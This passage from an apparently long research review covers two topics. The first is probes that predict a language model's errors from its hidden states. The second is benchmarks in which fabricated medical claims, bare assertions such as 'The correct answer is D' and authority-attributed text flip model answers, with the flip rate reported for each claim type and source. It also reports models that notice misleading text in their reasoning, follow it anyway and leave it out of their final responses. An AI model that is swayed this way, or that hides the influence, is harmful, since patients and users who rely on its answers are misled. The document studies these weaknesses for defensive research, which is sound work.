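| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On the four sets between TriviaQA and GSM8K, the direction had the highest AUROC in 22 of 24 comparisons. The exceptions were medals in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the assessor scored highest, and arithmetic in Llama 3.3 70B, where stated confidence scored highest at 0.91. On TriviaQA, the assessor in the table, a logistic regression, beat the direction in five of the six models, and a more flexible assessor in the appendix beat it in all six. The paper's claim that the direction outperforms black-box baselines therefore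 holds for new kinds of question but not for the kind used to train both methods.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the assessor learned correlations in the wording of trivia questions that don't hold for other kinds of questions, while the hidden states contain a more general signal of the model's competence. The results on new datasets support this. A difference of means is a very restricted predictor, and a fully trained probe on the same hidden states might have matched the assessor on TriviaQA.

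The researchers chose the layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions they had set aside, to avoid the bias of choosing it on the test data. The AUROC was low in early layers, then rose and levelled off at about the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, close to where other studies found the best truth probes in that model, and 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B. In Llama 3.3 70B it was layer 76 of 80, but the curve is nearly flat there, so the exact position of the peak means little. As few as 160 labelled questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as all 48,540.

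### The failure on mathematics

The direction learned from trivia questions was close to useless on GSM8K. Training on more trivia questions didn't help, which suggests that the direction was wrong for the task and not just noisy. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues propose that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may rely on different internal checks. But the same direction predicted success on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" quite well, so the difficulty seems to lie in problems with several steps. A classifier trained on GSM8K itself labelled 65% to 67% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction.

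Probes can predict mathematical errors if they are trained on mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on each model's successes and failures in mathematics and programming, using hidden states from before the model generated anything. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.84 over three sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words in the problem. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, question length alone predicted single-attempt success better than the probe did, at 0.73 against 0.68.

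Longer reasoning made prediction harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, at three levels of effort and took a majority vote over five answers. As effort rose from low to high, the share of problems it solved rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so some of the information remained in a form the linear probe couldn't use. It makes sense that a model's state before a long calculation should reveal less about the result.

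### "I don't know" replies

Some models in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions scored even further towards the wrong-answer end than questions the models attempted and missed, so the researchers suggest that the direction could equally represent confidence. However, they had counted the "I don't know" replies as wrong answers in the data used to find the direction, so some of this result follows from the labels.

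Individual cases also fit the idea that the score tracks how well known a person is. Among Mistral 7B's correct birth years, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers placed A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. Such a score can identify questions about obscure people, but it will tend to miss confident errors about familiar ones.

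### Averaging the probe scores of every layer

Most studies use only one layer. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer and averaged the scores. Each probe's input is the output of one attention head at the last token of the prompt. An attention head is a component that brings information from other tokens into the current one. For each layer, the researchers used the head that did best on the training data, but the choice hardly mattered, since random heads came within 0.7 AUROC points of the best (on a scale where 100 is perfect).

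Averaging helps because the layers make partly different errors. Suppose that the two groups' mean scores are 1.5 standard deviations apart at each of 32 layers, and that the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging the 32 scores keeps the same difference between the means but reduces the variance from 1 to (1 + 31 × 0.8) / 32, or about 0.81, which puts the groups 1.67 standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC rises from 0.86 to 0.88. If the correlation were 1, averaging would not change the AUROC.

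Guo and colleagues measured a gain of about this size. Across six models and three sets of true and false statements, the average across layers beat the best single layer in all 18 comparisons, by 0.55 to 5.15 points. Weighting the layers by how informative they are, while accounting for their correlations, did no better than a plain average. The differences between layers added little information to the average, and estimating the weights introduced errors. With one sixteenth of the training data, the weighted score was up to 9.2 points below the plain average.

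Those 18 comparisons concern the truth of statements in the prompt. Only the fourth dataset, TruthfulQA, tested errors in the models' own answers, which another language model judged. On that dataset, the averaged score reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.81. The next-best method, which learns how to combine the layers, scored 1.4 points lower on average but slightly higher for one model. Because results varied by 1.3 to 4.4 points between test folds, this is weak evidence that a plain average predicts a model's own errors better than a learned combination. The main comparison also includes no score taken from the model's output probabilities.

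### Fifty questions with right and wrong answers

*Correctness Is a Direction* returns to answers supplied by a dataset, and so to something closer to a question-level gap. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) appended the right answer and each wrong answer to a question, took the hidden state at the last token and scaled it to length 1. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the right one, and then averaged the differences:

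*d* = average over questions of [*h*(right answer) − mean *h*(wrong answers)]

To score a new answer, the researchers projected its hidden state onto *d*. Subtracting within each question cancels what the hidden states share because of the question's topic, as well as the effect of adding any answer at all. When they subtracted the state for an empty answer instead, the direction was more consistent between questions but much worse at choosing the right option, because it mostly represented the presence of an answer.

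The baseline chose the option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, choosing the option with the highest projection instead raised accuracy from 41% to 61% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 46% to 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, with a direction fitted to that dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 29% to 80%. The best layers were between 56% and 70% of the way through the five models, and using 100 labelled questions instead of 50 did not improve the results.

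These gains show that hidden states can rank supplied options better than uncorrected log-probability. But as in Cho and colleagues' comparison, only the hidden-state method was trained on labelled examples, and writing style may have helped it on TruthfulQA. A logistic regression trained on the same examples came within 2.1 percentage points of the direction's accuracy, so the advantage comes from the hidden states and labels rather than this particular geometry.

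Armstrong and colleagues also used the projection to classify single answers as right or wrong. On 1,999 question-answer pairs from ARC-Challenge, where the answers were again supplied options, the projection had an AUROC of 0.693 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. When a model wrote five answers of its own to each TriviaQA question and the projection chose among them, accuracy was 35.3%. Taking the model's most probable answer gave 36.0%, and choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to the format of the answers, which were longer and more varied than the short options used to fit the direction.

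Armstrong and colleagues fitted separate directions for science questions, high-school biology and TruthfulQA, and found them nearly at right angles. In three of the five models, every cosine between two directions was below 0.16 in absolute value. The highest value in any model was 0.31, between science and biology in Qwen-2.5-7B. They conclude that models keep factual correctness and resistance to common misconceptions in separate subspaces. They add commonsense coherence as a third subspace, because the science direction lowered accuracy on a sentence-completion task by 11 to 27 points.

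The directions for different datasets may be more alike than their low cosines suggest. Two directions fitted to different small samples of the same dataset would also have a cosine below 1. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science direction was nearly at right angles to the biology direction, yet it raised accuracy on biology by 20 points, while the biology direction brought no gain. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the biology direction's poor performance to its small and ambiguous sample. If they are right, noise from that sample must also have lowered the cosine.

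### The output may already contain the information

The model's own output probabilities are an obvious baseline for any score from hidden states, since they require no extra computation or labelled examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their direction with the model's stated confidence, which can be a poor predictor even when the output probabilities are informative. Cho and colleagues found that their geometric scores clearly outperformed output-based ones on TruthfulQA, but found little difference on ordinary questions.

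Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared probes with the models' own answers. They gave models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, always answered YES, so it was right on exactly half. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

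It would be easy to conclude that the model contained knowledge it failed to express. Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin between the model's two possible answers:

margin = log P(YES) − log P(NO)

The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model answers YES to all four and gets two wrong, although the margins rank both valid conclusions above both invalid ones. A threshold of 3.5 would correct both errors. Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar pattern. Its margins had an AUROC of 0.887 but averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. When the researchers fitted one new threshold and tested it on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

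| Qwen3 model | Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

These AUROCs measure how well valid conclusions are separated from invalid ones, not how well a model's right answers are separated from its wrong ones. The two are the same for the smallest model, because it always answers YES and is therefore wrong exactly when the conclusion is invalid. The margin alone could have predicted those errors fairly well. The probe added 0.076 to the AUROC in that model and about 0.01 in the larger ones.

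Comparing the margin with the probe gives a simple diagnosis for a model whose answers are no better than chance:

| Margin | Probe | Likely explanation | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates well | Separates well | The threshold is in the wrong place | A new threshold, or a few worked examples in the prompt |
| Near chance | Separates well | The information doesn't reach the output | Access to the hidden states |
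| Near chance | Near chance | Neither measure detects the information | Neither method |

Hidden states are needed only in the second case, which Villuri and colleagues found accounted for a small but nonzero part of the difference. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 of the 1,200 items wrongly, and the probe was right on 63% of those. Since the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0% and the model's was 93.2%, the probe must also have been wrong on about 30 items that the model got right. Replacing all the model's answers with the probe's would therefore gain about 20 correct answers in 1,200.

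The tasks were synthetic and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the difference may not carry over to clinical or trivia questions. Open questions also have no single YES-NO margin. Still, the result means that comparing a probe with the model's raw answers, or with an uncorrected threshold, can exaggerate the probe's value.

### Difficulty as a rival explanation

A probe can also succeed by recognising hard questions. Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 easy questions and 50 of 100 hard ones. A score based only on whether a question is easy or hard has an AUROC of 0.74, similar to many of the results above. But it can't identify the 10 easy questions the model will miss.

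A probe may predict errors from the subject of a question alone. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is weak on history but has learned about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that detects only the subject will predict failure on questions about Lincoln too. Villuri and colleagues found something similar when models wrote conclusions instead of judging them. Four simple features of the problem, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted errors on new structures better than any probe on the hidden states before the answer.

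Hidden states sometimes predict correctness better than simple features do. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe at the last prompt token predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. But length is a crude measure of difficulty, so some of the probe's advantage may come from aspects of difficulty that length doesn't capture.

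### What a geometric score has to add

Both objections lead to the same test. A geometric score, whether a projection, a distance or a question-level gap, should improve the prediction of errors after output confidence and difficulty have had their chance. As a logistic regression:

log-odds(error) = β₀ + β₁ · output confidence + β₂ · difficulty + β₃ · geometric score

For a multiple-choice question, output confidence can be the gap in log-probability between the model's top two options, which requires no answer key. The share of other models that miss a question is probably a better measure of difficulty than the question's length. Researchers would fit the regression with and without the last term and compare the two AUROCs on held-out questions. A nonzero β₃ in the training data isn't enough, because the improvement may be too small to matter or may vanish on new questions.

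The same design also works after the model has answered. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compared probes with a regression that used the answer's log-probability, the model's stated confidence and whether its first answer was right. Adding the words and lengths of the question and answer did not improve that regression.

Kirin came close to running the full test during the reasoning stage. After the audit, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of each solution and excluded solutions that had already stated an answer. The hidden states predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probability of the tokens so far. On 1,164 further questions, that probability combined with simple facts about the question predicted errors about as well as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states to this combination raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the interval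 included zero.

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe gave the right answer a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so its scores reflected more than difficulty. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which suggests that much of this information was visible in the text.

This last comparison is impossible for predictions made from the question alone, because every answer to a question starts from the same hidden state. Researchers can only test whether that state predicts one model's errors better than a general measure of difficulty does. For about 4,000 competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues measured difficulty using the results of students who had taken the same tests. The probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' results did at every level of reasoning effort.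 This is good evidence of a signal specific to the model, although the study did not compare the probe with the model's output probabilities.

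## How are questions with misleading context built, and how often do models fail them?

Researchers identify flips with a paired design. They ask a model each question on its own, ask it again with a misleading sentence or document added, and count flips only among the questions the model first answered correctly:

flip rate = (right without the text, wrong with it) / (right without the text)

targeted flip rate = (right without the text, supported wrong option with it) / (right without the text)

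The second rate counts only flips to a wrong option that the text supports. Papers on medical questions call the first rate the attack success rate and the second the targeted attack success rate.

### Why the first answer has to be right

Overall accuracy can hide flips from right to wrong, because added text also corrects some wrong answers. In one condition of MedMisBench, Zhou and colleagues gave models a true sentence supporting the right option and false sentences supporting all the others. The accuracy of Claude-sonnet-4.6 at low reasoning effort rose from 70.3% to 77.8%, even though the model switched to a wrong answer on 9.4% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Correct answers to questions it had first missed added about 14 percentage points.

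Leaving out the filter is more damaging in a test of geometry. Suppose the gap between the right answer and a wrong one is small for 100 questions and large for another 100. Without misleading text, the model misses 40 of the small-gap questions and 10 of the large-gap ones. Misleading text then flips half of the right answers in each group, so the flip rate doesn't depend on the gap. But the model now gets 70 small-gap questions wrong and 55 large-gap ones. A study without the filter would conclude that small gaps make a model easier to mislead, when they only predict the errors it makes without misleading text.

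### The problem of lucky answers

The filter is also unreliable if it uses only one answer per question. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. About 10 guesses will be right, so about 70 questions pass the filter. If the model guesses again on the second run, it will miss seven or eight of those 10 even with nothing misleading in the prompt, a flip rate of about 11%. The gaps on guessed questions are probably small too, so a geometric score could seem to predict flips when it only identifies guesses.

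Targeted flips, in which the model switches to the option that the misleading text supports, are less affected by this problem. When Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated questions without misleading text, 20.5% of the answers went wrong, but only 5.2% landed on the option that the text would have supported. With fabricated evidence in the prompt, 69.4% did.

Taking a model's most probable answer each time removes randomness, but a correct answer can still be partly luck because it can depend on the order of the options. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 general-knowledge questions from *MISLEADQA* with the options in three different orders. Of the questions that models answered correctly in the original order, they answered only 62% correctly in all three. On that smaller group, models chose the wrong option supported by false text in 55.3% of cases, compared with 71.1% when questions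 only had to be answered correctly in the original order.

Unfortunately, a strict filter removes the questions that a model only just gets right, where a small gap should matter most. It might be better to ask each question several times, record the share of right answers, and test whether the gap predicts flips among questions with a similar share.

### MedMisBench

Zhou and colleagues built MedMisBench from five existing sets of medical questions. MedQA and MedMCQA come from medical exams, and MedXpertQA contains expert-level questions. MedJourney follows patients through their care and is in Chinese. The fifth set, Humanity's Last Exam, contains very hard academic questions, only 93 of which were suitable. In all, they kept 10,932 of 25,726 questions.

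A language model first checked whether one type of false claim could plausibly support every wrong option of a question without making any of them right. Another model, Gemini-3-flash, then wrote a false sentence for each wrong option and a true sentence for the right one. This produced 48,889 false sentences, each paired with the wrong option it supports. When GPT-5.4 wrote the sentences for 600 of the questions instead, Gemini-3.1-pro's flip rate barely changed (63.0% against 63.8%).

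In the main test, each prompt included one false sentence. The table gives averages over 11 configurations, some of which are the same model at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Source | Questions | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with it | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 3,112 | 79.5% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| MedMCQA | 3,986 | 69.2% | 33.3% | 56.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 1,544 | 48.7% | 24.6% | 57.6% |
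| MedJourney | 2,197 | 80.8% | 45.3% | 48.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 93 | 21.3% | 8.6% | 74.9% |
| All | 10,932 | 71.1% | 38.0% | 51.5% |

The flip rate for Humanity's Last Exam is unreliable because the models initially answered only about 20 of its questions correctly. Over all questions, the targeted flip rate, which counts only flips to the option that the false sentence supported, was 45.4%. These made up nearly nine in ten flips.

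When the prompt included the sentences for all the options, true and false, the mean flip rate was only 18.7%. With a single false sentence, more reasoning lowered the flip rate of GPT-5.4 from 39.6% to 36.1% but raised that of Gemini-3.1-flash-lite from 37.5% to 54.0%. Warning three models that the added text might be false lowered their flip rates by 10 to 14 percentage points, to between 28.5% and 57.4%.

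### Which false claims do the most damage

Each false sentence belongs to one of five types.

| Type of claim | Example | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented exception | The mother's recent vaccination exempts the family from preventive antibiotics | 64.1% |
| Altered threshold | Metoprolol is indicated in a heart attack whenever systolic pressure stays above 90 | 60.9% |
| Reversed relationship or order | An antibiotic must come before the confirming scan | 53.4% |
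| Reinterpreted symptom | Fever, flank pain and blood in the urine count as a kidney infection | 50.4% |
| Irrelevant detail | A recent blister on the eyelid shows that the eye disease is herpes | 20.9% |

The mean flip rate also varied with the sentences' stated source. It was 69.5% for sentences attributed to an authority (such as a guideline or a discharge note), 65.2% for those with no stated source, and 18.5% for those attributed to the patient.

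The classifications by claim type and by source overlap, which makes irrelevant details look less misleading than they are. In the 8,627 questions that Linzmayer and Elhadad reused, the patient was the source of 787 of the 952 irrelevant details but only 360 of the 1,703 invented exceptions. If each claim flipped answers at the average rate for its source, the flip rate would be about 27% for irrelevant details and 58% for invented exceptions. Most of the difference between the two types therefore seems to come from the source.

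The effect of the source itself is more certain. Zhou and colleagues reassigned the sources on a subset of questions while keeping the question, the supported option and the type of claim the same. Gemini-3.1-pro flipped its answer on 15.7% of questions when the claim came from the patient and on 87.8% when it came from an authority.

### What the clinical panel found

A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries reviewed 89 cases. In 84.3% of cases, they judged that the original answer was still the best one after the false sentence was added, and in 73.0% they judged that the sentence was clearly false. Some recorded flips may therefore be defensible answers, which a study of hidden states would mislabel if it treated every flip as an error.

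The panel also rated the models' responses. In 34 of the 89 cases (38.2%), the answer was wrong, relied on the false claim and could have caused serious harm. Another 41 answers were wrong with low or moderate potential for harm. When a case had two reviewers, this count uses the more severe rating. Requiring both to agree lowers the 38.2% to 20.2%. At least 84% of the reviewed responses were wrong, compared with about 57% of the same three model configurations' answers to all questions with a false sentence, so the 38.2% does not measure the risk of serious harm from a typical answer.

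### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

All the false sentences in MedMisBench make a medical claim. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether the medical content matters, using the questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. They compared each false claim with a sentence that supports the same wrong option but has no medical content, such as "The correct answer is D." This sentence kept the claim's stated source, so a claim attributed to a guideline became "The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B."

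| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Targeted flips, fabricated evidence | Targeted flips, bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4,088 | 58.2% | 66.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5,729 | 35.6% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6,735 | 16.6% | 43.5% |

The assertion "The correct answer is D" caused more flips than the false medical claims in every model, and the difference was largest in GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the three. Perhaps a stronger model can check a medical claim against what it has learned but has no way to check a bare assertion. The effect depended heavily on the source, as it did with the false claims. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority, and 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient.

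Flip rates evidently also depend on the prompt. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's tests with fabricated evidence, GPT-5.4 flipped on 19.3% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The rate calculated from Zhou and colleagues' results, which used the same three sources and reasoning effort but different prompts, is about 37%.

### What visible reasoning did and did not prevent

All three models reason before they answer, but GPT-5.4 keeps its reasoning hidden. Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the models mentioned the misleading sentence, using 1,153 questions with reinterpreted symptoms and no stated source. gpt-oss-120b mentioned the sentence in its reasoning at least 94% of the time. Across the full set of questions, it still chose the wrong option the sentence asserted 62% of the time, so noticing the sentence didn't stop the model from following it.

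The final responses, which users read, revealed much less. The three models did not mention the bare assertion in 73% to 93% of responses, or the fabricated evidence in 10% to 54%. Among the responses that did not mention the assertion, 61% to 88% gave the wrong option it supported, compared with 2% to 15% for fabricated evidence. When a response doesn't mention the added text, the model may therefore have either ignored it or followed it.

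Linzmayer and Elhadad also looked for where in the reasoning the misleading text takes effect. They selected 40 cases in which the 14-billion-parameter model reached the wrong option without mentioning the text. They cut each piece of reasoning at regular intervals, attached the part before the cut to the same question without the misleading text, and let the model finish 30 times. Because the misleading text was gone, any shift towards the wrong option had to come from the reasoning.

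When the misleading context contained fabricated evidence, half of the completions ended in the wrong option once the model had about 35% of the original reasoning, compared with about 72% when the context contained only a bare assertion. Measuring hidden states partway through the reasoning might therefore detect fabricated evidence earlier than an assertion. But the experiment did not test ordinary reasoning for comparison, and a model may settle on its answer late there too.

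### True statements that do not apply

Misleading text can be true. MisleadQA contains 959 questions whose answers depend on a time, a place, or which of several people or things with the same name is meant. One question is about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. Its out-of-scope text correctly gives the wage for 2016, and its false text gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015, so both support the same wrong option. Every question also has "Insufficient information" as an option.

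Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Among questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, it chose the wrong option that the text supported in an average of 29.26% of cases with out-of-scope text and 75.38% with false text. One model, OLMo-2-13B, raised the out-of-scope average considerably because it chose the wrong option almost as often with out-of-scope text (72.79%) as with false text (76.67%). Without it, the averages are 20.55% and 75.12%.

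In a separate task on 200 of the questions, the models recognised only 62.4% of the time that the out-of-scope text didn't apply. When they recognised it, they still chose the wrong option 20.3% of the time.

Adding a passage with the right answer reduced the rate to 0.9% for out-of-scope text and 21.0% for false text. For false text, the rate was 3.9% when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false one did. An instruction to use only applicable text halved the errors caused by out-of-scope text, but mostly because the models then chose "Insufficient information", and right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%.

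### Conversations and long documents

In a clinical conversation, misleading text may arrive after the model has answered. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) had five models answer 1,273 MedQA questions and then sent a follow-up message. The most damaging messages contained several sentences supporting a plausible wrong option. When they presented such a passage as retrieved information, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 13.5%.

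MedQA questions come from the three steps of the United States medical licensing exam. On Step 1, which covers basic science, the follow-up messages with added context lowered accuracy by 28% to 46% of its original level, depending on the model. The drop was larger for all five models on Steps 2 and 3, which cover patient care, ranging from 37% to 55%. These figures are changes in overall accuracy, so they don't measure how many right answers changed to wrong ones.

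Manczak and colleagues found that added context did more damage on average than a suggested answer in all five models, which seems to contradict Linzmayer and Elhadad. However, Manczak and colleagues used more tentative suggestions. A typical message said that a senior clinician believed a certain option was correct and asked the model to review the question independently. The added context was also longer (4 to 10 sentences) and supported a plausible option, while the suggestions named a wrong option at random.

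*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) uses 920 pairs of real web pages, averaging 2,347 words per page. The pages in each pair give opposite answers to a yes-or-no health question. When given only the incorrect page, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer in 58.7% of the cases it had first answered correctly. Meditron3-8B, a version of the model trained further on medical text, did so in 31.9%.

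Several features of HealthContradict complicate a test of whether geometry predicts wrong answers. Its 920 cases cover only 81 questions, so a measurement taken before the document gives at most 81 independent values. The prompts tell the model to answer from the document, so some flips from a right answer to a wrong one are compliance. The instruction before the question also changes when there is a document, so the hidden states over the question differ between the prompts with and without one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flipped from right to wrong in 40.3% of all cases when the document was incorrect, but also in 15.3% when it was correct, so the long text itself may have caused some of the flips.

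In a related study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) gave models misinformation in clinical notes, social media posts and clinical vignettes. According to Zhou and colleagues, the study measured whether models accept a false claim and whether they detect the faulty argument around it. Accepting a claim is different from a flip, because a model can accept it without changing its answer to a medical question.

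### What these sets offer a test of geometry

MisleadQA, like Linzmayer and Elhadad's prompts, puts the added text last, so researchers can measure the hidden states over each question once and compare them with the outcome for every added text. Each misleading text supports a known wrong option, so researchers know which gap to measure.

MedMisBench allows an even better comparison because it has a false sentence for every wrong option. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and the gaps to B, C and D are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.4. A researcher could ask the question three times, each with the false sentence for a different wrong option. If small gaps make a model easier to mislead, the sentence for B should mislead it most often. The question is the same each time, so its difficulty can't explain differences between the three results. Some false sentences might be more persuasive than others,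 but bare assertions avoid this problem because only the letter changes.

The labels for claim type and source also let researchers compare questions within one type and source, as Linzmayer and Elhadad did when they studied the models' reasoning. Whether a claim comes from a guideline or a patient has a very large effect on flips, but a hidden state measured before the misleading text contains no information about the source. Mixing sources would therefore make any measure of the question look like a weaker predictor of flips than it is.

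The main limitation is that outside researchers can read hidden states only in open-weight models. All six models in MisleadQA are open, but only three of the 11 configurations in MedMisBench are (Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 26B and MedGemma 27B). These three are also among the easiest to mislead. With a single false sentence, they flipped on 59.4% to 65.1% of questions. With sentences for all the options, they flipped on 31.7% to 52.0%, while GPT-5.4, Claude-sonnet-4.6 and Gemini-3.1-pro all stayed below 10%. In Qwen3.6-27B and MedGemma 27B, about 30% of the flips caused by a single sentence went to an option that the sentence did not support, so the gap to the supported option may be the wrong one to measure for those questions.

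## What does misleading context do to the representations?

A model computes its answer from its hidden states, so when misleading text flips an answer, some of the states after the text must have changed. The change could take several forms, each affecting a probe differently. Measuring the change can detect an error but can't predict one from the question alone.

### Four possible effects

Suppose the right answer to a question lies at 1.8 along the truth direction, a wrong answer lies at 0.4, and the boundary is at 1. Misleading text might bring true and false answers in general closer together, leaving these two at 1.2 and 0.9. It might rotate the truth direction, so that the answers differ mainly along another axis and a probe fitted without the text no longer separates them. It might move only the answers to this question, putting the right one at 0.7 and the wrong one at 1.5, while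 the same boundary still works for other questions. Or it might leave the answers at 1.8 and 0.4 but change the output in another way, such as by leading the model to copy an option named in the text.

Researchers can tell these effects apart by comparing an old probe, fitted without the text, with a new probe, fitted with the text present.

| Effect of the text | Old probe, misled question | Old probe, unrelated questions | New probe |
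|---|---|---|---|
| The groups move closer | Smaller gap | Smaller gap | Smaller gap |
| The truth direction rotates | Little or no gap, or a reversed one | Little or no gap, or a reversed one | Normal gap |
| One question's answers cross the boundary | Reversed gap | Normal gap | Normal gap on unrelated questions |
| The output follows something else | Normal gap | Normal gap | Normal gap |

A study that uses only a probe trained without the misleading context can't show whether the truth signal has disappeared or moved to another direction. The two effects can also occur together, or in different layers.

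### Measuring rotation and stretching

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context rotates the difference between a true and a false answer, and whether it makes the difference longer or shorter. They gave a model a statement and told it to write either a completion that supports the statement or one that refutes it. They did this with and without a passage of context, which made four prompts per statement. At every layer, they took the hidden state at the end of each prompt, just before the model began to write, and subtracted:

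*v* = *h*(true completion) − *h*(false completion)

This gives one vector with context and one without. They compared the two vectors in direction and in length:

θ = arccos( *v*_with · *v*_without / (‖*v*_with‖ ‖*v*_without‖) )

relative length = ‖*v*_with‖² / ‖*v*_without‖²

An angle of 0° means context left the direction unchanged. A relative length above 1 means the two states are further apart with context. The paper describes this measure as a ratio of distances, but the formula squares the lengths, so a value of 1.34 corresponds to a distance about 16% longer. Each gap is the difference between the two states for a single statement, measured in the whole space, and the reported figures are averages of these gaps.

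The four models had 3 to 12 billion parameters. The statements came from four datasets, which Adarsh and colleagues divided into eight sets. Three sets contain claims about borders, politics and science with evidence from fact-checkers, one contains claims about films with a synopsis, and two concern whether a bill is relevant to a company. The last two sets share the same statements, but the context agrees with what a model has learned in one set and contradicts what it has learned in the other.

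In all four models, the angle was close to 90° in the early layers, fell sharply towards the middle of the network, and then levelled off or rose again. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, it began to fall around layer 9 and was lowest near layer 15. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, the fall began at layers 14 to 16 and ended at layers 20 to 25. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so the early layers probably contain no stable direction for context to rotate. Probes usually read truth best in the middle layers, where the angle is smallest. The angle never reached zero, and in the later layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen it rose again for the contradicting context and for the political claims.

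Relative length peaked in the middle layers, almost always above 1, and then declined. The table shows the values at the last layer.

| Model | Sets with a value significantly above 1 (of 8) | Agreeing context | Contradicting context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 5 | 1.16 | 1.26 |

Adarsh and colleagues conclude that context generally increases the separation. At the last layer, it does so clearly for Llama and in 20 of the 32 combinations overall. They also report that contradicting context changes the geometry more than agreeing context does. This is true of the angle, but at the last layer agreeing context lengthened the gap more in three of the four models.

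### Why a wider gap need not mean fewer errors

In Llama and SmolLM, even context that contradicted what the model should have learned widened the gap between right and wrong answers in the hidden states. An operator who saw a wide gap therefore could not infer that the context was sound. These results also make it doubtful that a wide gap measured with context present means the model is less likely to err.

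The gap can also widen in the whole space while shrinking along the direction that a probe measures. Suppose the two answers differ by (2, 0) without context and by (1, 2) with it. The gap has widened, with a ratio of squared lengths of 1.25. But the vector has rotated by 63°, and the gap along the original direction has halved from 2 to 1, so a probe fitted along that direction without context would give the two answers closer scores.

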